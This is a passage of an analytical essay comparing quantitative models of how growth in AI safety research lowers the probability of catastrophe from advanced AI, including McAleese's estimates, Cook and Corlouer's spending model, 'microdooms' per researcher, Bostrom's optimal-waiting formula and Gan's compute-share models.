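McAleese published his estimate in August 2022, a month before his first headcount. He reasoned that if nobody had done alignment work, the risk from superintelligent AI might be 90 percent or more. His lower limit was Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent for this century, which already allows for a serious effort to reduce the risk. Since some work had been done by 2022, he chose 50 percent.

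The fall of one point a year is a guess, because he could not tell how diminishing returns, a growing field and easier research would combine. He added that the average rate would be linear even if progress was not. This average does not help with an early arrival date, because an average over fifty years reveals little about the first five.

The worked model can explain a straight line, since a problem of unknown size and an exponentially growing field produce one, but it doesn't easily produce his slope of one percentage point a year. That slope would require the field to grow only 7 percent a year, and a month later he measured 28 percent. To reconcile the two, the range for D would have to cover almost eleven orders of magnitude instead of three, or each researcher would have to get much less done as the field grew.

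He wanted only the right order of magnitude, because he was comparing AI risk with other risks. That precision is enough for asteroids and nuclear war, where the gap is about 300-fold, but the gap is smaller for dangerous new technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other risks from human activity add up to about 8 percent this century, or 0.08 points a year if the risk is spread evenly. If alignment research reduces the risk by a tenth of a point a year instead of one point, there is almost no case for delaying AI.

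### Models of when to spend

Some models treat the growth of the field as something funders choose. The published model most similar to the worked model is in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the EA Forum. It treats the amount of research needed and the date AGI arrives as unknown, and gives each a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Funders decide once a decade how much to spend and invest the rest. If they have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, they keep the remaining money, and otherwise everyone dies.

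With an even chance of AGI by about 2050, the best schedule peaks at 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the peak rises to 5 percent. If it is a hundred years away, the best schedule is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year. The post lists its unrealistic assumptions, including that money turns into research instantly and at any scale.

Using a bell curve lowers the chances by only 3 to 5 percentage points. At 21 percent growth, a log-normal distribution for D with the same centre and spread as the worked model's range gives chances of 11, 23 and 39 percent for 2030, 2035 and 2040, compared with 14, 28 and 42 percent in the worked model. The yearly gain now increases instead of staying constant, because the total is approaching the middle of the distribution, where probability is most concentrated.

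A reader asked how the model would work for people instead of money. The post's reply assumes that the field has 1 percent of the labour it needs, that recruiting and training give a 20 percent return, and that the median date is 2050. On those numbers, everyone should build up the field until 2050 and then use about 30 percent of each decade's labour for research. The first version treated research labour as used up, though a researcher can go on working for decades. Correcting this did not change the advice for the next three decades. The 20 percent return is close to the growth rate fitted to the headcounts, but in this model the field grows that fast only if nobody does research. An analyst who takes 21 percent growth from the headcounts and also assumes that everyone does research full time has left nobody to recruit and train.

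### Research, influence and money

In the model by Cook and Corlouer, the stock of research R changes according to

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR

where x is yearly spending on research. The exponent η measures diminishing returns, α measures whether existing research makes new research cheaper, and λ is the rate at which old research loses value. Cook's guesses were 0.3, zero and −3 percent a year, and he said he had spent at least five minutes on each parameter and sometimes no more. Influence over AI developers follows a similar equation but fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years.

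They needed a growth rate only for the past. To estimate the research stock in 2022, they assumed that funders had spent $198 million since 2005, with spending growing 25 percent a year. Future growth is an output of the model because it depends on how much funders decide to spend. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and up to 35 percent if AGI is near and safety is hard. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3 percent.

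If η is 0.3, ten times the spending produces only twice as much research in a year. If the same exponent applied to people, a field growing 28 percent a year would raise the chance of success in the worked model by 1.1 percentage points a year, almost exactly McAleese's guess. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that his guess and his growth rate can both be right if people get far less done per person in a larger field. However, counts of papers show no such fall in output per author.

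Their results also give an independent check on the logarithm. With their standard settings, the probability of success, slightly discounted for later dates, is 32 percent. Halving the funding lowers it to 22 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it to 67 percent. In the worked model, halving all effort lowers the probability by 10 points and a tenfold increase raises it by 33, so the two models agree closely near the present level of funding. They differ at low funding because Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve is flat at the bottom. With a tenth of the money, their probability is 9 percent, a loss of only 23 points.

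The first of these changes soon happened to the field. They had estimated that $4 billion was committed to AI safety, based on fortunes totalling $32.3 billion. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt within weeks of publication. In a later addition, they replaced single guesses with ranges for nearly every parameter. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, which still supported the basic advice to spend more but not the highest rates.

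They think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research nobody in their group of funders pays for, such as work at universities. If there is a great deal of it, the funders' choices hardly matter. The model also treats all funders as one, although real funders respond to each other's grants. It lets funders spend heavily after an alarm shortly before AGI arrives, but the value it gives that spending wrongly depends on whether the equations measure money in dollars or in millions of dollars. The main results assume no alarm.

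Two months later, Cook (2022) estimated in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* how much a funder gains from knowing more accurately when AI will arrive. He compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. If a funder is nearly certain of the later forecast, then learns that the earlier one is right and changes plans accordingly, the probability of success rises by a relative 40 percent, though the detailed results give 35 percent. The relative gain from the opposite discovery is 20 percent. Changing one's confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points makes almost no difference.

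Cook also writes that people who are very confident of an early date have the most to gain from checking, which seems to conflict with his summary. His results cover several levels of difficulty, so both statements may be true in different cases. In all of them the benefit comes from changing the spending plan, so somebody who can't change it gains nothing from a better estimate of the date.

### Sharing the risk reduction among researchers

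The three models in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measure each researcher's contribution in microdooms, or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe.

- Logarithmic: a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points. One more career, added to 350 people, averts 49 microdooms.
- Pareto: the 350 people already working have cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for nine tenths of that. The average is 286 microdooms each, but the median is only 31.
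- Linear: growing from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 points, so each new career averts about 10 microdooms.

The figure of 49 follows if n people remove 20 × ln(n)/ln(100,000) points of risk. On that formula, the first 350 people had already removed half of the 20 points. This agrees with the Pareto model's assumption, but there is no evidence for it. The 286 is an average of credit for past work and doesn't measure what the next person to join would contribute. This is why the Pareto results don't depend on the ideal size of the workforce, which a commenter found odd.

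None of the three models includes a growth rate. A reader commented that *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* probably understates how many people will work on the problem. This matters most for the logarithmic version, where the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the size of the field. That version's 49 microdooms fall to 29 with McAleese's figure of 604 people, and to 4 with the roughly 4,000 people that 21 percent annual growth would bring by 2035.

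The worked model uses the total effort at arrival, so there is no need to choose one headcount. Somebody who joins in 2025 and works until AI arrives adds 5 researcher-years to a total of about 8,200 if it arrives in 2030, or 15 to about 54,900 if it arrives in 2040. If every shortfall leads to catastrophe, those contributions avert about 89 and 40 microdooms. The shorter career averts more than twice as much risk because so few people will have contributed by 2030.

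The post converts its results into lives saved and argues that safety work beats the health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Several readers rejected that step. One cited an old argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, against taking such expected values literally when the evidence is weak. Another noted that most research has little influence, that someone else might have done it later, and that its effect usually fades soon after publication. These objections apply equally to the worked model, which counts every researcher-year at full value.

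### Risk that falls at a fixed rate

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) does not model the workforce and instead assumes that safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by the same fraction g every year. Launching after t years therefore carries a risk of p₀(1 − g)^t, where p₀ is the risk of launching now. Bostrom weighs this risk against the deaths that occur during the wait. People alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and he assumes they could live about 1,400 more with it.

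The best waiting time in his simplest model is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where r = −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best waiting time | Risk at launch |
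|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing and soon unnecessary if it achieves a great deal. The longest waits come in between.

McAleese's numbers belong in the top row, with a 50 percent risk that falls by one point, or a fiftieth of its value, in the first year. He concluded that delay would help. He and Bostrom disagree because Bostrom counts every death from old age and disease as a harm of waiting, while McAleese counted only existential catastrophes. The worked model starts with a risk near 99 percent that at first falls by about 3 percent of its value a year, and for those numbers the formula gives a wait of about 27 years. Different estimates of p₀ and g for the same field of researchers can therefore support launching immediately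 or waiting a generation, and nobody has measured p₀ or g.

A growing workforce could enter only through g. Bostrom lets this rate change in a more detailed version, but the change comes from access to the finished system. Progress is moderate before AGI exists, very fast for the first weeks or months afterwards, fast for about another year, and then slow. Once AGI exists, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. If he is right about this burst, researcher-years just after AGI becomes available are far more useful than earlier ones, and a sum that stops at the arrival date leaves them out.

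He restricts the analysis to people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Including them would make extinction much worse than the deaths caused by delay, and so would favour longer waits. He also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, such as development moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

### Gan's models of computing power

Gan links effort to risk most explicitly. Safety research builds up knowledge S, which multiplies the monthly danger at any level of capability by e^(−S). With 5 percent of computing power on safety, S grows by 0.086 a month. A year of this adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

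More safety effort speeds up learning only slightly. The speed of learning is proportional to ½ + ½√(s/5%), where s is the share of computing power used for safety. Doubling that share from 5 percent makes learning 21 percent faster, and using all computing power for safety makes it 2.7 times as fast. A twofold error in measuring safety effort would therefore matter much less here than in the worked model.

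Growth in computing power drops out of the calculation. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so the amount used for safety grows eightfold over the 18 months the model covers. Knowledge still grows by the same 0.086 every month, because learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety, not the amount. As in the worked model, exponentially growing effort produces steady progress, but here the progress is a steady percentage cut in danger rather than a steady rise in the chance of success.

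A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), applies the model to three competing companies. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If they keep racing but each uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety, five times the usual share, the chance falls only to 53.6 percent. In the worked model, five times the effort has the same effect on risk however it comes about, whereas here extra time lowers the risk much more than extra people or chips.

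Much of that result comes from the 0.086, which Gan set to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a twelve-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan calls his numbers a scenario, not estimates. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable AI exists, and if development takes less than about 13 months, it can't reproduce the racing speed he assumed.

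In his other paper, Gan works out what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to cap the monthly danger and delay development by at most a year. Even if all computing power goes to safety for the 30 months available, it can do both only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as the fitted value. Gan then describes a policy in which a company does only safety research at first and then repeats the full-speed development path. The productivity this policy requires is at most 21 percent above the minimum that any policy would require. It leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

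These guarantees need a lower limit on how much danger a month of research removes, just as the worked model needs an upper limit on D. A regulator could estimate this productivity from the results of early safety work before committing to a deadline, but only if researchers could observe how much the danger had fallen.
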